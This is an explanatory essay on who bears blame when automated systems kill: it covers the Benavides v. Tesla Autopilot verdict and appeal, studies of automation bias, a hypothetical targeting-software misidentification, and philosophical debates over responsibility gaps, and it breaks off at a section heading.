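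On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home through the Florida Keys in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Its cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. A message on the display warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal, but the car kept steering itself. About a minute later he dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

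The road ended at a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert, but the driver was looking at the floor. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

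The Tempe car had misidentified what it detected. McGee's car apparently identified the main hazards but did not respond to them, so more accurate identification alone would not have saved Benavides Leon. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled the automatic emergency brake.

The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot made drivers complacent and that Tesla let them use it on unsuitable roads. The owner's manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software allowed it on this two-lane country road. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had urged Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers' attention better, but Tesla did not respond.

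Tesla's data on McGee were probably the most damaging evidence. In three months of ownership he had received 23 "strikeouts", which Autopilot imposes on inattentive drivers. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

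The lawyers also pointed to Tesla's advertising. In a company video, Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later found the name "Autopilot" misleading. But the link to McGee was weak, because nobody showed that he had seen the video or heard those claims, and he said Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car.

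Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was entirely to blame. He had told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking". He admitted that he knew it was his job to stop at signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Insurance Journal reports that Tesla's lawyer told jurors no driver-assistance system on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

Tesla's best argument came from the victims' own experts, who conceded that barring Autopilot from that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have been distracted by his phone and crashed in any car. But a driver whose car is steering itself has less reason to retake the wheel quickly. According to Insurance Journal, McGee told jurors that he had counted on Autopilot to make up for his errors and felt that it had let him down.

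### From 33% to $243 million

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the whole verdict at $329 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla. The other $129 million or so was compensation for the victims' losses. Under comparative fault, Tesla owes only its own share of that:

0.33 × $129 million = $42.6 million

$42.6 million + $200 million = $242.6 million, or about $243 million

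McGee's 67% comes to about $86 million. The Benavides family had settled with him in 2021 for an undisclosed sum, and Tesla does not have to make up any shortfall. With the same percentages, Tesla could have owed most of the $129 million, perhaps less a credit for McGee's settlement, in a state where a victim can collect the whole sum from any party at fault.

Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). It later asked Judge Beth Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Bloom refused in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal.

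Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, in case No. 26-10858. No decision was public by early December 2026. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, filed with groups that include property insurers, asks the court to reverse the verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for business interests, mainly challenges the punitive damages in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). It argues that they have no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

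That argument is mistaken because the percentages compare McGee's fault with Tesla's, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company can act with reckless disregard for life even if a driver behaves worse. Tesla has a better argument in its manual, on-screen messages and strikeouts, which suggest that it tried to keep drivers attentive. The victims' lawyers can reply that the strikeouts showed Tesla its efforts weren't working. They argue that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla released it before it was safe.

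The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also joined the case on Tesla's side. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that they want the court to throw out the verdict or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensation, as they say Florida law requires. The cap would reduce what Tesla owes only if the court counted Tesla's $42.6 million share alone as the compensation. Punitive damages would then be capped at about $128 million, and Tesla's total bill would fall to about $170 million. If the court counted the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above the punitive damages the jury awarded.

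### Other drivers and other juries

In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla left a freeway on Autopilot, ran a red light in Gardena, California, and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. According to Newsday, the case was believed to be the first felony prosecution of a driver using a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

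In both Tempe and Gardena, the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. A prosecutor can prove fairly easily that a driver failed to watch the road, but proving a crime by a company usually means tracing decisions that many employees shared. A civil jury can find both the driver and the company at fault.

Even so, Tesla won two Autopilot trials in California before it lost in Miami. In April 2023 jurors rejected a claim by a driver whose car had swerved into a kerb. That October another jury cleared Tesla over a crash that killed the driver, Micah Lee. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Lee had been drinking and says the jury had "no trouble" clearing the company, although three of the twelve jurors disagreed. It adds that *Benavides* was the first of these cases with a victim outside the Tesla. Jurors may be more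 willing to deny damages to a careless driver's family than to people who were standing beside a parked car.

Few of these disputes now reach a jury. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a suit in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a fire engine with Autopilot on, killing the driver and injuring his brother. In June, Tesla had settled another suit over a pedestrian's death. Both settlements avoided a public finding about Tesla's share of the fault.

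### The inquiry into poor visibility

A regulator can act on a dangerous feature without dividing the blame for any one crash. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that still needs a driver's supervision, after four crashes in conditions such as glare or fog. NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026.

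NHTSA's engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that, according to the agency, the self-driving software fails to warn drivers when its cameras can't see properly, and Tesla may be under-reporting related crashes. CBT News reports that an update by Tesla might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. An engineering analysis often comes before a recall but is not a finding of defect. According to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*, if NHTSA finds a defect and Tesla refuses a recall, a panel would consider whether to force one.

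A driver deserves less blame if the car doesn't warn that its cameras are blinded, because a normal display gives the driver less reason to take over. The same would be true of an analyst whose screen still showed "launcher, 91%" after dust had covered the drone's lens.

### What carries over to a military strike

The reasoning about foreseeable misuse applies well to targeting software. Suppose the program that mislabelled the well-drillers' truck also recorded how long analysts looked at each image, and the log showed that most of them confirmed labels within two seconds. Anyone who received that log would be in much the same position as Tesla with McGee's 23 strikeouts, and could no longer say they had expected careful checking. But the vendor might never see such a log if it were kept on a classified network, in which case the warning would count mainly against the commander.

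Marketing claims also matter, but probably less than in a car case, because an army can run its own tests and question the vendor's engineers, which an ordinary car buyer cannot do. The claims matter more if they reach the people who use the system, and they may be one reason some of Centcom's staff expected Maven to flag old records.

Logs would be as useful after a strike as they were in Tempe, where they contradicted the driver's first account and revealed the company's design choices. But they help victims only if someone outside the organisation at fault can read them. The NTSB is independent of Uber and the police, but armed forces usually investigate themselves, and they decide how much to publish.

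The drillers' families would also lack a defendant like Tesla that they could bring before a jury. They could not sue the US Army for negligence, and secrecy might end a suit against the vendor. Even if they reached a jury, comparative fault could reduce what they recovered, because some states let jurors assign fault to a party that nobody can sue. Suppose jurors set the families' losses at $10 million and divided the fault as in *Benavides*, with 67% for the Army and 33% for the vendor. If each party owed only its own share, the vendor would pay $3.3 million, and the families could not make the Army pay the other $6.7 million.

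## Is it fair to blame the person who approved the machine's answer?

Even if jurors assigned the Army 67% of the fault for the drillers' deaths, they would not have decided how much of that share belongs to the analyst who looked at the truck for forty seconds and confirmed the label "launcher". The analyst is easy to blame for personally confirming the label. But to do better, the analyst needed information about the software's common errors, enough time to look, the skill to tell a folded drilling rig from a launcher, and the authority to refuse.

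Other people supply most of these. The vendor knows how its tests went, and the commander decides on training, staffing and what happens to someone who delays a strike. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act, which covers civilian systems, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organisation using it to choose overseers with the necessary skills. The same split would suit the case of the drillers' analyst, who controlled little except how carefully to look and whether to speak up.

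### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can protect the system in a similar way, by absorbing the moral and legal blame despite having had limited control. She adds that this can happen by accident or on purpose.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts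 that the operators made things worse but objects that the coverage drew attention away from the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored earlier faults.

The idea is easy to overuse, because automation does not prove that an operator had little control. Elish opens her article with the Uber crash in Tempe, where the safety driver was streaming a television show and so deserved at least some of the blame she received. Whether the idea applies to the drillers' analyst depends on what a reasonably careful person could have done in the same position.

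### How readily do people follow a machine?

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong answer, as the drillers' analyst did, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's answer despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the predicted rate of changing answers was 20% among people with the least AI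 background, 25% among those in the middle, and 16% among those with the most.

These percentages include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, who then had no reason to switch. They also don't show that switching was foolish. Participants did barely better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five rounds with no time limit, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

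*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports much heavier reliance among 135 students and 423 American adults, the latter recruited online, who played drone operators. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as enemy or civilian, and had to remember the mark on one of them. A robot, which had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the students changed their identification 58.3% of the time and the online adults 67.3%. In those cases the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online adults' from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

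Looking longer could not help these participants because the mark they had to remember was gone. The experiment is good evidence about people who cannot check an answer, but weaker evidence about analysts, who can zoom in or ask for another pass.

Neither study tested soldiers as a group. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. Across all kinds of advice, cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the civilians hardly reacted to this information. That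 helps the drillers' analyst, since trained people seem to use information about testing when they are given it.

Military training may not explain the whole difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians, and had scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with the civilians' 52%. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the trial counts suggest that it includes people who had already given the right answer.

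People may also rely on a machine more or less than they say they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But someone with automation bias may not notice it, and resolving a moral dilemma is a different task from labelling a truck.

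Real analysts could do better than these participants because they have more training and know that lives depend on them, but they could also do worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that expertise is not full protection either, citing 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. In both the aircraft and the drone experiments, participants gave their own answer first, whereas the drillers' analyst saw "launcher, 91%" from the start.

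A commander should therefore expect some analysts to accept wrong labels. This does not excuse all of them, because the cadets rarely switched to a wrong answer when they could check it.

### Two reviewers and 49 false alarms

How much blame a reviewer deserves for missing false alarms may depend on how much time they had. Suppose one reviewer has two minutes for each flag and catches nine in ten false alarms, while another has 20 seconds and catches two in ten. Of the 49 false alarms a week on the road in the earlier example, the first would let about 5 through and the second about 39. The second seems far more blameworthy if we ignore the difference in time.

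An inquiry could test how much the time limit mattered by giving other trained reviewers 20 seconds with the same images. If they also missed most of the false alarms, the main fault would lie with whoever set the limit. If they caught most of them, the second reviewer was probably careless or worse trained than the others.

Longer checks would have added little work on this road. At 20 seconds each, the week's 68 flags take about 23 minutes, and at two minutes each they take about 2 hours and 16 minutes. If time explains the whole difference between the reviewers, less than two extra hours would stop 34 more false alarms. On fifty such roads, the longer check would take about 113 hours a week, roughly the work of three analysts, compared with about 19 for the shorter one. A commander who chooses the shorter check accepts part of the responsibility for what the reviewers miss, unless the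 vehicles cannot wait.

The commander could also notice the problem without knowing which vehicles were harmless. If neither reviewer rejects any of the 19 real launchers, the first approves 24 of the 68 flags and the second approves 58, or 85%. When tests and the traffic on the road suggest that only about 28% of flags are right, an approval rate of 85% is a clear sign that the second reviewer is approving too many.

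Kahn and colleagues think Israel's use of Lavender, a system that generated targets from lists of suspected fighters in Gaza, reflected the levels of confidence its commanders had accepted. They think early reports suggesting that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. If they are right, longer reviews might have changed little, because the reviewers were applying a standard that others had set.

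### Measuring the reviewer's share

Engineers have tried to calculate how much a human reviewer contributes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the human's share as the part of the uncertainty in the outcome that the machine's output does not explain. For a system that labels targets, the formula is:

human's share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

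Z is the decision whether to engage a vehicle, and Y is the software's label. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty given by H = −Σ p log₂ p for outcomes with probabilities p. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains for someone who knows the label. The human's share is 0 if the label lets that person predict every decision, and 1 if the label doesn't help.

The careful reviewer approves 24 of the week's 1,000 vehicles. Someone who doesn't know the labels faces an average uncertainty of 0.163 bits about each decision. Someone who knows the labels has no uncertainty about the 932 unflagged vehicles, assuming the reviewer never picks one of them. Each of the 68 flagged vehicles has a 35% chance of approval, which gives 0.937 bits of uncertainty, or 0.064 when averaged over all 1,000 vehicles. The reviewer's share is 0.064 / 0.163, or about 39%.

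| Reviewer | Flags approved (of 68) | Harmless vehicles let through | Human's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches nine in ten false alarms | 24 | 5 | 39% |
| Catches two in ten | 58 | 39 | 13% |
| Approves everything | 68 | 49 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each flag | 34 | about 25 | 32% |

Douer and Meyer find that the human's share of responsibility shrinks as the software improves. In their example, it falls below 20% once the software is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, even though the person has the final word. They conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, and warn that it may expose people to unjustified legal liability.

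The obvious objection is that the formula measures influence, not duty. The reviewer who tosses a coin checks nothing and rejects about half of the real launchers, yet scores much higher than the one who catches two false alarms in ten. A reviewer who approves everything out of laziness scores 0%, and so does one whose commander forbids rejections, though only the second has a good excuse. Douer and Meyer themselves distinguish a person's duties from their causal contribution, so they do not need to claim that a low score proves innocence.

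The calculation is more useful before anyone uses the system. If even a diligent reviewer would score close to zero, the force should not present that person as an effective safeguard. But the published example assumes a perfectly rational reviewer who knows how good the software is, and it ignores time pressure. It therefore leaves out the conditions that most limited the drillers' analyst.

### Whom do observers blame?

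Juries and newspapers assign blame without calculating anyone's influence. Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver controlled the car and a second was supposed to step in if needed, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as the drillers' analyst and software did, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in the first two studies.

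Participants also blamed the machine less for the same mistake when a person supervised it (57 on average) than when another machine did (68). This is close to the effect Elish described. A low opinion of machines does not seem to explain it, since *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of the research, found that participants rated humans and machines as equally competent. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the gap was less than three points in the largest of the five published studies, which had 2,000 participants.

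Other researchers have found the opposite. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes a study of partly automated cars in which people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found more blame for machines, but it compared automated cars with human drivers, not a machine with its supervisor. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham) used vignettes that included military decisions. Two of its three studies found no difference in blame between humans and machines that broke the rules. The humans and machines in those vignettes acted independently, whereas an analyst is meant to check the software.

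Closeness to the harmful act may explain some of the variation. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) found that people blamed soldiers less when the soldiers had handed their duties to robots. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI had similar, moderate freedom to act, participants put more blame on whichever carried out the harmful act. If this holds in war, people will blame an analyst who confirms a target more than a soldier who switches on an autonomous weapon, even if the analyst has only seconds to decide.

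None of this makes the blame fair. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) found that people blame such drivers even for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid. A jury with the same tendency could blame an analyst for missing something that nobody could have seen in the time available.

### When can a reviewer refuse?

One reply is that the analyst took on a duty to refuse by accepting the job, which exists so that somebody can disagree with the software. The officer and the legal adviser relied on the analyst's confirmation, so an analyst who could not tell what the truck was should have said so.

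The drone experiment gives this reply some support. The students who switched to the robot's answer rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 before switching and about 48 afterwards, so they knew they were unsure when they switched. But they could choose only "enemy" or "civilian". An analyst who also has a "cannot tell" button can act on doubt without claiming that the software is wrong.

Refusing to confirm one label is much easier than refusing the job. Soldiers usually cannot resign in the middle of a deployment, and a replacement would face the same screen. Declining to confirm a doubtful label should be ordinary work, but it becomes unrealistic if the commander ranks analysts by speed, or if the system sends each rejected image to other analysts until one agrees. Douer and Meyer call this kind of situation a double bind, in which a person has a role but lacks the authority to perform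 it.

Written procedures can also take away the operator's choice. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation's decisions rather than the operator's automation bias. An analyst who follows such a procedure has a good excuse, unless the mistake is obvious on the screen.

Refusal has a drawback too, since some of the rejected vehicles will be launchers. But a commander who sees many refusals can add time, staff or a second sensor. If analysts instead confirm images they cannot read, the commander may never learn that the checks are failing.

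How much blame the analyst in the drillers' case deserves depends first on how clear the image was. If a trained person could have recognised the drill within forty seconds, the analyst should have refused to approve the identification, whatever the score, and deserves part of the blame. If not, the analyst could still have reported that the image was inconclusive, as long as the unit accepted such reports. An inquiry could check the unit's records to see how often analysts had refused before, whether anyone then looked at the vehicle again, and what happened to those analysts afterwards.

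## Can a wrongful death leave no one to blame?

Suppose the inquiry clears the analyst because no trained person could have recognised the folded drill on that screen. Suppose it also finds that the vendor tested the software carefully and that the commander had good reason to trust the results. Two men are dead, and it seems wrong that nobody should be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

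### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. He starts from the ordinary rule that people are responsible for what they control. A manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office elevator that keeps adapting to traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings while in use.

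Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot control what it learns later. Blaming the commander for choices that the weapon made would be unfair. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Together the two articles support this argument:

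1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controls or can foresee the particular errors of a system that learns.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
4. So when such an error kills someone, nobody deserves blame for the death.

Sparrow then adds two steps:

5. A just war requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
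6. So it is wrong to use a weapon whose killings typically leave nobody responsible.

Sparrow's main reason for the fifth step is respect. If nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill, he writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". He adds that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason is that courts cannot prosecute war crimes without someone to charge. He accepts that an occasional accident may be nobody's fault, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. An army could declare the commander responsible for everything, but Sparrow thinks this would only move the injustice from the victims to the officer.

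Matthias instead thinks society will not give up learning machines, so it must find moral and legal ways to deal with the gap. Oimann (2023) finds later writers still split between those who think solutions can work and those who consider the problem unsolvable.

Sparrow stipulates that his aircraft makes no targeting error and has correctly identified the soldiers as surrendering. The drillers, by contrast, died because of a misidentification, and people often excuse honest mistakes by human soldiers. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) adds the condition that a responsibility gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. If a careful human spotter could reasonably have taken the folded rig for a launcher, nobody would blame the spotter, and the same mistake by software would also be a terrible accident, not a gap in blame.

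### Could anyone have controlled or foreseen the error?

The claim about control and foresight is the weakest part of the argument. On the earlier figures, a commander could expect about 49 false alarms a week on that road, even though nobody could have known that the software would mislabel this particular truck. Similarly, not knowing whom they will hit doesn't excuse someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street.

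Matthias considers the statistical reply in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, this does not guarantee against errors, so it does not help to decide who is responsible. But people can be responsible for risks even when no outcome is guaranteed. In another footnote he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without advertising their dangers, and calls this "a different point". For targeting software it is arguably the main point, because the decision people can fairly judge is the decision to use a program with a known error rate.

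His argument works better for systems that keep learning in use. If a neural network stops learning before delivery, testers can show it thousands of images and count its mistakes. A system that keeps adjusting itself in the field may soon differ from the one they tested, although somebody still decided to let it keep learning.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that child soldiers leave no gap in responsibility. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver drive off alone is negligent. This is a good answer when the weapon is unfit for its task, but it is less helpful when the weapon has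 passed demanding tests and still makes a mistake, because then nobody has been negligent.

Himmelreich tries to show that even a careful commander has the relevant control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if the commander does not give it, the outcome occurs in none of them.

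Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone over the road with orders to destroy launchers. The commander does not control whether the drone hits the drillers' truck, since in similar situations the same order would have led it to strike another vehicle or nothing. But the commander does control the broader outcome that the drone is in the air and may or may not strike something. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer is still responsible, even without control over which victim dies.

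One could object that controlling this broader outcome is little more than controlling whether the drone takes off, and nobody had denied that the commander controls that. Himmelreich can answer that this is enough, because launching the drone creates the risk, and the commander must justify that risk. But his view has the awkward result that two commanders who give the same order at the same risk are responsible for the same thing, even if only one drone kills civilians. The drillers' families would probably want someone to answer for the deaths, not just the risk.

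Himmelreich also describes other options for philosophers who want to give the families that answer. Some hold that people can be responsible for bad results partly due to luck. Others trace responsibility for the death back to an earlier decision the person did control, as we do with a drunk driver who can no longer steer.

Himmelreich also uses "responsible" to mean something weaker than blameworthy. In another of his examples, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and the climber and a ranger die. The leader must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if the decision was careless or reckless. Himmelreich therefore gives a good reason to think that a commander must always answer for the risk, but he neither shows nor claims to show that a careful commander deserves blame.

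### Could the machine take the blame?

Sparrow excludes the machine because he thinks punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer. An army could cut a robot's pay, lock it up or destroy it, but this wouldn't be punishment if the robot felt nothing. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in the way punishment requires, Sparrow thinks it would count as a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a soldier would not save a life. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the wider worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

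Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong*, takes the opposite view from Sparrow, arguing that there are "no killer robots, just us". His point is helpful when an army says that "the algorithm" chose a target, since people built, bought and launched it. But it does not establish which of those people did anything wrong.

### A failure rate that someone answers for

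Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will leave nobody to blame, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong to use. They start with the example of a bridge, which its designers must make reliable enough given its cost, its usefulness and who bears the risk if it fails. They call this required reliability the tolerance level. If a bridge limited to 5-ton vehicles collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But nobody may be to blame if the bridge is swept away by a flood expected once in 300 years and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere.

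With some products, a single failure is weak evidence about whether the product is good enough. If it is acceptable for a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug isn't good enough. The company may owe that patient compensation, but it isn't to blame if it was right to sell the drug.

Simpson and Müller argue that public authorities should set the tolerance level for autonomous weapons, engineers should build to it, and commanders should respect the conditions of use. Anyone who fails in their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. They also require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows.

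Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, consider it close to begging the question to assume that someone can set a reasonable standard for AI, as engineers do for bridges. Critics doubt that anyone can, because AI's behaviour is harder to predict and depends on many parties. The objection is weaker for software that no longer changes and has a measured error rate. Still, a test result may not hold for long in war, because the enemy will try to make the software fail.

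Averages cause another problem. Suppose an all-human force wrongly strikes 10 trucks in every million journeys, whatever kind of truck they are. New software cuts this to 4 in a million for ordinary trucks but, having never seen a drilling rig, raises it to 50 in a million for rigs. If one journey in a hundred is by a rig, the overall rate is:

0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 50 = about 4.5 wrong strikes per million journeys

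The average risk has fallen by more than half, while the drillers' risk has risen fivefold. Simpson and Müller's principles rule out this trade-off. They reject a policy, borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman, that would cut expected deaths among 20 million people from 40 to 11 but make one million of them five times as likely to die. They argue that those who impose a risk must be able to justify it to each person exposed. By that standard, the tolerance level would have to hold for drilling rigs as well as for trucks in general. An official who checked only the average could be to blame for the drillers' deaths.

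### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody deserves blame for a wrongful death, perhaps someone could agree in advance to take it. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing would accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, in exchange for the prestige of the office. That person needs no other causal link to the harm.

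Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal in 2022, which *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) examines in detail. They describe the decision to design or use an unpredictable weapon as a "moral gambit". The people who make this decision know the weapon may do things nobody intended, and accept responsibility for those things as individuals, not as representatives of an organisation. They must have good information about the system, and the institution must provide audits and ways to put mistakes right. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, so their proposal would not have permitted an autonomous strike on the drillers' truck.

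The main objection is that accepting blame may not make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to go to prison for her son's crime has not committed it. If a general accepts blame in writing for every strike in a campaign, and a sensor fails in a way nobody could have detected, the signature does not make the general careless. It does give the families someone who has promised to explain, apologise or resign. That may be worth having, even though the general would be acting to keep a promise rather than to atone for a wrong.

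A defender could reply that the general did more than sign, because approving a weapon while knowing that nobody can predict it is a gamble with other people's lives. That is true, but if the gamble was reckless, the general would deserve blame even without signing anything. Accepting responsibility in advance adds little to the general's guilt, though it identifies who must answer and may make that person read the test report more carefully.

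Chomanski doubts that it would change much in practice. He imagines Jay, a senior official who takes the gambit and loses, and argues that the US military would probably not hold him to account. Nobody was punished for the 2021 Kabul drone strike, and Chomanski quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report saying that commanders had little reason to pursue investigations that might cast doubt on their own judgement. Jay might still feel responsible, and Chomanski accepts that this matters. But relatives who learn Jay's name and then see nothing happen to him get little of what Sparrow thought they were owed. The opposite danger is that an army punishes Jay to protect the people who were at fault.

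### Four things that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one kind of responsibility gap, a gap in culpability. They add three others, which can occur even with software that does not learn.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the drillers' case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone took proper care |
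| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | The officer can say only that the screen showed "launcher, 91%" |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain themselves to the public | The army cannot explain the label because the vendor keeps its methods secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | The vendor and the army each think the other is checking for civilian lookalikes |

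Separating these makes it easier to see what people still owe when nobody deserves blame. The officer can explain why the strike seemed justified. The state can compensate the families, as the drug company might compensate its patient. The vendor can add drilling rigs to its training images, and the commander can stop using the software over that road until that is done. They all now know about the weakness, so anyone who could fix it and doesn't will be at fault next time.

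The gaps also need different remedies. Software that explains its labels would help the officer, but it would not help the public if the army refused to answer questions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a technical or legal fix for one gap to close the rest.

But they use the word "gap" very broadly. One of their examples is a soldier who knows the law of war but uses a new AI weapon unlawfully, because of poor training or pressure from superiors. In that case, somebody trained the soldier poorly or applied the pressure. A gap in active responsibility before a strike will often be why someone deserves blame after it.

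### Many hands, or a culprit nobody can find

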